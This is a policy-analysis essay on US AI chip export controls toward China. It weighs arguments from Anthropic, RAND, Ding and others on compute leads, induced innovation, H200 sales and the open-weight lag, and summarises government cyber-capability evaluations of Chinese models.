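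RAND's Lin and Heim also reject the claim that scarcity makes Chinese developers more inventive. They note that American companies with plenty of chips keep finding efficiencies too, and that a chip shortage limits the experiments that lead to discoveries. If less compute led to better innovation, they add, startups with few chips would lead the field. But startups are also short of money, staff and data, which weakens the comparison. A shortage could also steer researchers toward methods that suit small clusters, even if it reduced the total number of discoveries.

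### One leading side or two

Amodei focuses more on the best models than Heim does. He predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He expected American companies to have those chips. If China also got them, both countries would have such AI, in what he calls a "bipolar" world, and he thinks China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If China did not get the chips, the United States and its allies would lead a "unipolar" world, at least for a while. He believes that lead might last because AI can help build better AI.

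He considers well-enforced export controls the only thing that can keep China from getting millions of chips. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips don't trouble him, because he doesn't believe the controls were designed to stop purchases of that size. He argues that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion or a hundred billion. That reasoning doesn't cover sales that Washington permits. If delivered, the nearly 900,000 chips that US officials approved for Chinese companies would come close to a million without any smuggling.

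In a 2026 paper, Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and says the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To reach that goal, it wants the government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centers, close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and curb distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Otherwise, it warns, Chinese models will stay only a few months behind, and China may gain more from them by adopting them faster.

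Anthropic bases its optimism on the hardware. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and a study's estimate that the US would have eleven times as much compute as China if the restrictions are strengthened. Anthropic does not show how it gets from these figures to a lead of 12 to 24 months. By a rough calculation, at the usual pace of one doubling of training compute every six months, an elevenfold shortfall would put China about 21 months behind.

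The same calculation gives a lag of about 16 months for the shares in Heim's chart, yet he expected Chinese models to catch up in 2025. In 2026 DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind on reasoning. Graylin says the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening controls. He does not explain how he measured that gap, but none of these estimates is evidence that the gap in models is as large as the gap in chips.

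Anthropic blames smuggling, foreign data centers and distillation, so it expects the gap to widen once governments deal with them. Heim's explanation, that a country can concentrate its compute on a few projects, would hold even if enforcement were perfect. Others who believe compute decides the contest also expect a shorter lead. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China trails by only three to six months through 2028, while trying to steal American algorithms and models. Anthropic's own range ends at two years, and its chief executive, Amodei, told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a larger gap "isn't feasible".

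### Whether returns to scale continue

This argument assumes that more compute keeps adding valuable capability. In Amodei's example, each tenfold increase in spending raises the share of tasks a model solves by 20 percentage points, so a $10 billion model would solve them all and extra chips wouldn't improve the score. An advantage in chips stays valuable only if there are harder tasks worth the cost of solving.

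Amodei answered that the most valuable capabilities lie further up the curve, and that researchers sometimes find something new to scale. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new in early 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. He conceded that this let several companies build good reasoning models at about the same time, but expected the opportunity to disappear as everyone spent more. If such methods appear often, though, each one will give developers with fewer chips another chance to catch up.

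### How much a lead of months is worth

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the value of a short lead in AI. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI spreads similarly, a lead of a year or two in models matters little, and the long-term drawbacks of the controls, such as a more independent Chinese chip industry, matter more. Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

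Ding mocks Anthropic for always placing transformative AI about two years away, in 2026–2027 in Amodei's essay and in 2028 in the later paper. This is partly unfair, because the paper's forecast is that such systems will arrive by 2028, which is consistent with 2027. Ding also rejects Anthropic's claim that a government can field a new military capability in weeks. A reader of his newsletter objected that he barely considers AI that speeds up its own development. Ding does mention the possibility, but he points to the organizational work involved. He cites a small OpenAI team that had AI write all its code for a time and spent every Friday cleaning up the results.

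The dispute is largely about timing. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but called that period "almost irrelevant" because the contest would be decided by 2030 at the latest. If Ding's slower timetable is right, China could, by Amodei's own estimate, erase much of the American chip advantage before AI has its main effect on national power.

Amodei also values a lead because it would allow time for safety work. He said that with a two-year lead, American developers could spend six months making their systems safe without falling behind. Ding is not convinced that a large lead makes AI safer, and he warns that tighter chip controls would make cooperation with China harder.

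A lead could also end early. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one reader argued that China could steal the first such models almost immediately, though it might still lack the chips to run them at a competitive scale. Amodei thinks protecting models from state theft for two years is possible but "quite challenging". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage a bid for AI dominance with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. They agree that AI chips may come to define a nation's power, but think an attempt at monopoly would be destabilizing.

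### Who gains from the argument

Anthropic has a commercial reason to want weaker Chinese rivals. According to *DeepSeek Made It Even Harder for US AI Companies*, R1 was about 27 times cheaper than OpenAI's o1, and such competition threatens the prices that American developers can charge. Graylin adds that AI companies and their investors benefit from talk of a decisive race because they want lighter regulation and more government funding. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that Anthropic released its paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attributed the paper to fear of competition, though a Chinese newspaper is unlikely to be neutral about American controls.

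Amodei says he wants to prevent Chinese military dominance and that everyone should share in the benefits of AI. He suggested to ChinaTalk that American companies could rent their models to Chinese users for work on medicines or energy while blocking military uses. That would share some of the benefits and also turn potential competitors into customers. But commercial interest can't be the whole explanation for his support of the controls, because RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation don't sell AI models and reached similar conclusions. That interest is a better reason to be cautious about claims outsiders can't check, such as how much Chinese developers gained from distilling Anthropic's models.

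## The case that scarcity breeds efficiency and defeats the controls

Critics of the controls accept that China is short of advanced chips but think the shortage has helped it in some ways. The Brookings commentary of January 2025 argues that companies with easy access to chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently. Engineers at DeepSeek knew they couldn't reach top performance by adding more hardware, so they worked on their training methods instead. The commentary predicts that China will eventually make its own leading-edge chips. China would then have both ample computing power and the efficient methods it developed during the shortage.

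Angela Zhang, a law professor, takes the same view. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) quotes her calling China's efficiency gains "a direct response to the escalating export restrictions". The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* adds that, without the restrictions, Chinese companies might have copied American companies' massive capital spending.

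The case combines three mechanisms, and each could be real without the others. Scarcity may lead engineers to methods that save compute. A ban on foreign chips may guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. American companies may lose both revenue and influence over the software that Chinese developers build on.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, published soon after R1, examines five assumptions in American AI policy: that chip controls will throttle Chinese chipmaking, that Chinese AI will stay mostly in its home market, that other countries will remain dependent on American technology, that US developers can stop rivals from free-riding on their investments, and that energy demand will grow with AI demand. Rhodium finds weak points in these assumptions, but it doesn't think DeepSeek removed the need for large amounts of compute. It also observes that US policymakers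 no longer dispute that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance and have implicitly accepted this drawback. A critic therefore has to show that the drawback outweighs whatever the controls achieve.

### Which techniques the controls could have caused

Economists call it induced innovation when a rise in the relative price of something leads people to invent ways to use less of it. John Hicks proposed the idea in 1932 to explain why so many inventions save labor. If the idea holds for chips, Chinese developers will work harder than American ones to save compute, and they will save most on whatever the export controls made scarcest.

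The export rules left V3's cluster short of fast communication between chips. DeepSeek's methods of working around the slow links suit the H800 so well that the analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, took them as strong evidence that DeepSeek had used H800s. A developer with H100s would have had less reason to do this work. But the work mostly recovered performance lost to the rules, since V3 ran at an ordinary fraction of its chips' peak speed.

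V3 was cheap mainly because of its mixture-of-experts design, 8-bit arithmetic and compressed attention memory, which would help a developer with H100s just as much. Mixture of experts fits the scarcity argument poorly, because it depends on the links between chips that the rules had slowed. A company designing only around the H800's weakness might have avoided it.

A general shortage of chips would still be a reason to want all of these techniques, so it matters how short of chips DeepSeek was. Amodei guessed that it had a third to a half as many chips as its American rivals, and replied that it was therefore not much more constrained than they were. His guess was based on a SemiAnalysis estimate, which CSIS breaks down as at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s, in servers that cost $1.63 billion. If this is right, DeepSeek had a lot of chips for a startup.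 But a company with half its rivals' chips has some reason to economize, so Amodei's reply suggests that the controls had some effect, though a small one.

DeepSeek's history also suggests that its interest in efficiency began before the controls. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies had as many. High-Flyer traded at high speed by computer, where tiny delays cost money, and CSIS describes it as obsessed with computing efficiency, though more with cutting delays than with reducing the number of operations. RAND suggests that DeepSeek's efficiency may stem from that early access to chips, which would make it partly a product of abundance. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) finds a combination of well-chosen hardware purchases, in-house expertise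 and many incremental improvements, rather than a single breakthrough.

According to CSIS, some of DeepSeek's techniques were new, while American companies had already discovered others and kept them private. The controls can't have been necessary for the techniques that these unrestricted companies also found. Scarcity may explain the new ones, but American companies were already adapting them by early 2025, which suggests that developers with plenty of chips also find them useful.

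In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been his company's problem, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. He also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. CSIS attributes this to using the H800 instead of the H100. That seems too high for the chip alone, given how well V3 ran on it, so the figure probably includes other disadvantages.

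Liang's figure can be used to estimate roughly how much innovation scarcity would have to induce. CSIS cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the whole field takes about eight months to make up a factor of two and about 15 months to make up a factor of four. Scarcity would have to produce that much extra progress just for Chinese developers to offset their disadvantage. They would also have to keep their advances to themselves, but DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail.

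The exception is a technique that helps more on poor hardware than on good. Methods for coping with slow links are of limited use to American companies with fast ones, so they remain valuable to China even after DeepSeek publishes them. They also make Chinese chips more useful, and DeepSeek has already tested V4's data-transfer method on Huawei's Ascend. The Diplomat argues that efficient models have created a market for China's less advanced chips. This version of the innovation argument depends on whether Chinese companies buy those chips.

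### Why Washington began selling second-tier chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued for years that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Nvidia would gain directly from sales to China, but the Trump administration adopted much of Huang's reasoning.

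The idea is to sell China a chip that is better than anything it can make but worse than what American companies can buy, so that Chinese developers keep using American hardware, Huawei loses the orders it needs to improve, and the United States keeps its lead. In July 2025, after the government said it would again allow sales of the H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described this as selling China America's "fourth best" chip. According to Quartz, he said he wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build" and get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said the same day that the sales could deprive Huawei of market share.

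In December, the administration allowed sales to China of a much stronger chip, the H200. According to an anonymous source in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), President Trump concluded that selling it carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from a complete ban on AI chips to flooding the Chinese market in order to overwhelm Huawei.

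If Huawei's systems really were comparable to the H200, Chinese companies would have little need for Nvidia's chip, and selling it to them would do little to hold Huawei back. If the H200 was clearly better, it could win customers from Huawei, but it would also give China computing power it couldn't otherwise get. Selling the H200 works best in the narrow range where the chip is just good enough to win orders but adds little to what China can do.

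The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, ties chip sales to American supply rather than to a target level of scarcity in China. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay orders from US customers, and total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. Official statements also gave economic reasons for the policy. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying that it would support jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. The government was also to collect a 25 percent tariff on the chips.

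Congress produced a version closer to the original idea. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) objected in July 2025 that even the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. In August it proposed selling only chips slightly better than the best China could make in commercially relevant quantities, and limiting China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's. That would preserve some Chinese dependence on American chips with less damage to the American lead, but officials would need to know what Chinese factories could produce and how many chips China already had.

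### How Beijing responded

The plan could work only if China was willing to stay dependent, and Beijing was not. Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting and told technology companies to halt their H20 orders, according to a Financial Times account cited in Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. In August 2025 regulators steered state-backed organizations and infrastructure projects away from the H20, and customers canceled many contracts. Four days after Trump announced the H200 sales that December, Sacks doubted that they would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said in an interview quoted in Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, and he attributed this to a desire for "semiconductor independence".

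Beijing let in enough H200s for work that domestic chips did badly and reserved the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July 2026 report that officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to favor Chinese processors for inference. The first approved deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer had a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

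By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Far fewer chips had therefore reached mainland China than the nearly 900,000 the US had approved.

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which American rules allow, at a list price of over $35 billion. Beijing was therefore largely responsible for Huawei's protected market in 2026, since Washington had approved the H200 and Chinese buyers were eager for it.

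Supporters of Huang's view can answer that the controls taught Beijing to fear dependence. Some evidence supports this. High-Flyer had bought its A100s without difficulty, and Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year to October 2023, not all of it for AI. Beijing's toughest known measures against Nvidia came in 2025, after almost three years of American restrictions. But China had wanted to replace foreign chips for years, and by 2025 Huawei also had a more usable alternative. Even if the controls did change Beijing's attitude, lifting them has not reversed the change.

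Imports may also take fewer orders from Huawei than proponents of the argument assume. According to Rhodium Group, the US expects SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, to struggle to meet domestic demand. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it gets from SMIC, imported H200s meet demand that Huawei can't, without reducing its sales. Guaranteed customers would then matter mainly because they make investors and the state more willing to pay for new factories.

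Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November 2026, without giving a reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had already refused most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If he is right, the halt should do little to help Chinese chipmakers. A sharp rise in their orders afterward would suggest that American competition had been holding them back more than it seemed.

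### Revenue and software

Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that H200 sales could bring in $10 billion a year if China accepted the chip, as Asianet Newsable reports. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter before it stopped selling them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. That is a rate of $9.6 billion a year, even with most of Beijing's restrictions in place.

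But a sale that Nvidia can't make in China is lost revenue only if nobody else buys the chip. CSIS argues that supply had limited Nvidia's sales since 2022, so every chip sent to China would have been taken from a customer elsewhere, usually an American one. Larry Ellison, the cofounder of Oracle, said that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang over dinner in 2024 to take more of their money. In November 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the new rule on foreign data centers would not affect total revenue because Nvidia had a backlog of orders. The investment bank Jefferies had forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Kress had reason to reassure investors, but her statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that controls deprive American chipmakers of money for research. That claim would be stronger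 if the shortage ended.

The loss of influence over software is harder to measure and could last longer. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving a model to a Chinese chip means adapting or rewriting code. Each company that switches finds faults in the Chinese software and trains engineers to use it, which makes switching easier for the next company. Customers who have switched may not return when Nvidia is allowed to sell again.

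After three years of controls, the switch away from Nvidia was far from complete. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, said in December 2025 that the training of leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing's later guidance allowed Nvidia chips for training and favored Chinese chips for running finished models (inference). Inference software is therefore likely to switch first, and CSIS and Rhodium expect demand for inference compute to grow.

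### Evidence that would settle the question of cause

The best evidence on whether the controls caused DeepSeek's efficiency gains would be a dated record of when American developers discovered each of its techniques, but that record is in the companies' private files. Public data allow weaker tests. If the controls caused the gains, the efficiency of Chinese models should have improved faster after October 2022 than before, and faster than that of American models. CSIS sees only the continuation of an existing trend. V3's large efficiency advantage over Meta's Llama 3.1 suggests a faster improvement, but Llama 3.1 is only one American model, and it has a design that needs a lot of compute.

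Comparing Chinese companies with one another would be more informative. Some can use large numbers of Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, while others depend on the chips they have in China. If scarcity drives efficiency, the companies with fewer chips should need less compute for the same performance, after allowing for the quality of their staff and data. Companies that receive many H200s should also start to put less effort into saving compute.

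Even a clear result would not show that the controls had helped China overall, because no one can observe how China would have done without them. CSIS thinks it entirely possible that China would already have been ahead in AI, while an article in The Diplomat describes a hypothetical China that spent heavily and learned less.

Domestic substitution is easier to test, because the test only requires both governments to let Chinese companies choose between American and domestic chips. They came closest to that before April 2025, when Washington still allowed H20 sales to China and Beijing had not yet told companies to halt their orders. If SemiAnalysis is right, DeepSeek alone acquired 30,000 H20s.

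## The case that controls buy time but cannot deny a capability for good

Some researchers accept that more chips keep a developer ahead, but doubt that a chip shortage can permanently prevent anyone from gaining a particular capability. The argument predates DeepSeek's models. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) worked out what happens when the cost of training a model to a fixed standard keeps falling. Heim later argued at RAND that China's total compute matters more than its best model.

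### Wider access and a moving frontier

In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in a standard collection, ImageNet, with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues attribute such declines to cheaper hardware and better algorithms, which they combine in one expression:

performance = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. A given level of performance therefore takes less money each year, so more people can reach it, which the paper calls the access effect. A given amount of money also buys a better model each year, which it calls the performance effect.

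In one illustration, a large developer, a smaller company and an individual all start out unable to build a model with some "Capability X". As methods improve, the large developer can build one first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large developer has moved on to something better. If everyone's spending stays constant, the order never changes. In practice, the largest developers have widened their lead by raising their spending faster than others and keeping some of their best methods secret.

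The same improvement can thus preserve a lead and spread a capability. This is acceptable to a government that only wants better AI than its rival, unless performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has brought little benefit since. A government that wants to keep a rival from a dangerous use has a harder task, because the access effect helps the rival gain that capability however good the government's own models become.

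Ball (2025) applies this distinction to the export controls in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He is affiliated with the Foundation for American Innovation, among other organizations. He thinks the controls have worked "reasonably well" at limiting China's ability to maintain a frontier AI ecosystem, by which he means the benefits an economy gets from using compute widely. But if frontier AI is a kind of weapon, he adds, "export controls are unlikely to stop" adversaries from getting it. A weapon may need only a few running copies of one good model.

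Ball's point is weaker where AI systems compete against each other. Pilz and colleagues note that in direct contests, such as automated trading, a small advantage over the opponent can decide the outcome. If AI-controlled drones fought each other, last year's model might be of little use, so a lead would keep its military value. Ball's point is stronger for attacks on targets that don't improve, such as software that nobody updates.

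Ball doesn't expect the economic effect to last forever either. He calls a rival computing ecosystem "an inevitable outcome", after which the controls stop working as a foreign policy tool. But such an ecosystem requires China to make advanced chips in large numbers, which Amodei expected to take 10 to 15 years. A single capability can become affordable much sooner.

### How long a control delays a capability

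Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and a rival can afford only 10^24. The rival has to wait until better methods have cut the requirement a hundredfold. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

log(required compute / available compute) / log(g).

The rival waits about 4.2 years if the compute requirement falls threefold each year, and 2 years if it falls tenfold. If export controls cut the rival's compute to a tenth, or 10^23 FLOP, the requirement must fall a thousandfold before the rival can meet it.

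| Yearly fall in required compute | Wait with 10^24 FLOP | Wait with 10^23 FLOP | Delay added by the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |

The rate in the bottom row comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, and is far above most estimates. It is the rate at which the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls.

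The added delay in years is log(k) / log(g), where k is the factor by which the control cuts the rival's compute and g is the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year. The formula doesn't include the original requirement, so the delay is the same whether the rival was close to the capability or far from it. A leaky control adds much less delay. If it only halves the rival's compute, it adds about eight months when the requirement falls threefold a year and under four when it falls tenfold. In every case the control delays the capability but does not deny it, and faster progress shortens the delay.

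These figures assume that the rival's compute stays constant. If it doubled every year while the requirement fell threefold, the gap would shrink sixfold each year. The original wait would then be 2.6 years, and a tenfold cut in the rival's compute would add only 1.3 years. The effect of a control that stops the rival's compute from growing builds over time, so it delays more distant capabilities by longer. In this example, it would add 1.6 years to the wait for a capability that needs 100 times the rival's current compute, and 3.2 years for one that needs 10,000 times as much.

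The rate also depends on which methods the rival learns about. If leading developers kept enough secrets that the compute the rival needs only halved each year, a tenfold cut in compute would add 3.3 years instead of 2.1. Guarding algorithms therefore makes chip controls more effective. But a rival that steals a finished model, or downloads one whose parameters its developer has published, doesn't have to wait until it can train its own.

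Under the controls, a rival has to wait again for each new capability. A government that could hold its rival to a tenth of its own compute year after year would therefore have a lasting lead, even though the rival eventually got every capability. So someone can believe both that the controls work and that they don't deny any capability for good.

A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that training compute used to be a good proxy for the total compute a capability requires, but that reasoning models also need a lot of compute each time they work on a problem. A rival might be able to train such a model before it had enough compute to use it much.

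### The falling price of a fixed capability

The cost of using a model has also fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2025) collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on three tests: GPQA Diamond, competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified. This accounts for reasoning models that are cheap per token but use many tokens per answer. They then estimated how the price of running a test changed over time for models with equal scores, excluding any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

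The price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The estimate for SWE-bench is much less certain than the others because it rests on only 21 data points.

A country under chip controls wouldn't necessarily benefit from the whole decline, since part of it comes from better hardware and part from competition among sellers. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to them, so profit margins should be small. After adjusting for hardware prices, they still found a decline of about threefold a year. They define algorithms broadly, including better data and distillation.

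*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts this rate at 3.22 on GPQA Diamond, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and finds it close to the rate for pretraining. Under the delay formula, a tenfold cut in compute could therefore delay a capability by 1.2 to 5.3 years. A policymaker deciding whether the delay justifies the controls would want a much narrower range.

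On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, controls would delay the newest ones least, and those are usually the ones governments worry about most.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models available rose 3- to 18-fold each year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. A country with few chips might therefore run last year's best model cheaply but struggle to run this year's. Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond with higher spending per test.

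Hardware requirements have fallen similarly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A copy of the original analysis on Longterm Wiki puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card priced under $2,500. The comparison uses GPQA Diamond, the Artificial Analysis index, users' votes and a broad knowledge test. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

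Export rules can do little to stop someone from running a model that fits on a gaming card. But someone had to train that model on a larger cluster before publishing it, and one card can serve very few users at a time.

### How soon anyone can download it

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other users no longer need to train their own. The open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open one, is therefore a better guide to worldwide access than any estimate of training costs. It differs from the gap between the US and China because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

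*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), using other organizations' data, estimates a lag of four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Epoch's older estimate was 5 to 22 months. Raschka's and AISI's figures come from different dates and tests, but both are well under a year.

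A control that slows Chinese developers could also delay criminals elsewhere who use Chinese open-weight models. This benefit appears limited. If all Chinese open-weight models had disappeared, Amazon's would still have been available, so by Raschka's measure the worldwide lag would have grown by at most 84 days.

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models' lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine months, citing tighter rules on rented chips and better defenses against distillation. This is only a forecast, but a few extra months of lag is roughly what we would expect if controls delay capabilities rather than deny them.

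### The lag in cyberattacks

General scores may hide differences in the capabilities that matter most for security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks that test individual hacking skills. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

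AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. A complete attack on it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model released seven months before it.

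AISI concludes that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It says the results can't be used to draw inferences about other capabilities or to predict whether open models will match the unusually large advances of two closed models in April 2026. It may also have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

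The delay formula can also estimate the compute shortfall that would produce a given lag. If required compute falls threefold each year, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to having between a half and two thirds of the leader's training compute. If it falls tenfold, the same lag corresponds to having between a quarter and a half. Both shortfalls are much smaller than the sixfold to elevenfold national gaps in compute that RAND and Anthropic cite. Chinese developers may be concentrating their chips on a few models, copying from stronger ones, or both.

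### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, with strong scores on general benchmarks. A week later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls. The assessment used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and measures how far it gets toward a working attack.

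| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws used to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 was therefore far behind in the most serious kind of attack, although it was the strongest open-weight model the institutes had tested. It also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so in six and seven. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. The simulated network has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for triggering alarms.

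The gap in scores doesn't translate easily into months. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the US models in the headline comparison were unnamed, so readers can't tell from the averages when a US model first scored 32 percent. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability also has a wide margin of error because it depends on ExploitBench alone. A later comparison, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), put Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index.

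K3's general ability seemed closer to the frontier. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged it at least four months behind, and most likely six. He added that the lag was shorter than before but that "the months are denser now", meaning models improve more each month. The gap in ability can therefore stay the same or grow even as the lag in months shrinks.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on outputs from Claude, which blocks advanced hacking requests. That would explain why K3 did better on general tests than on cyberattacks. Whatever the cause, the difference supports AISI's warning that a lag measured for one capability may not apply to another.

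The scores also overstate the difference for an ordinary criminal. The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public has to use them with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Someone without special access might therefore get more help with an attack from K3 than from a stronger American model.

### What defenders can do with the time

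The main reply to the claim that controls only cause delay is that delay can be enough. AISI describes the lag as "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models before everyone has similar abilities. A software company can use a strong model to search its code for flaws, then fix them and release an update. If users install the update before a comparable open-weight model appears, attackers with that model will find fewer flaws to exploit.

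This works best when the defender's model finds most of the flaws that a later, weaker model could find, and when repairs are permanent. The time it takes to install repairs matters as much as the model's skill. A browser that updates itself within days could benefit greatly from a four-month lag, but a hospital or water utility that keeps the same equipment for ten years might gain almost nothing. An extra year from chip controls would help such an operator only if it used the year to replace the equipment.

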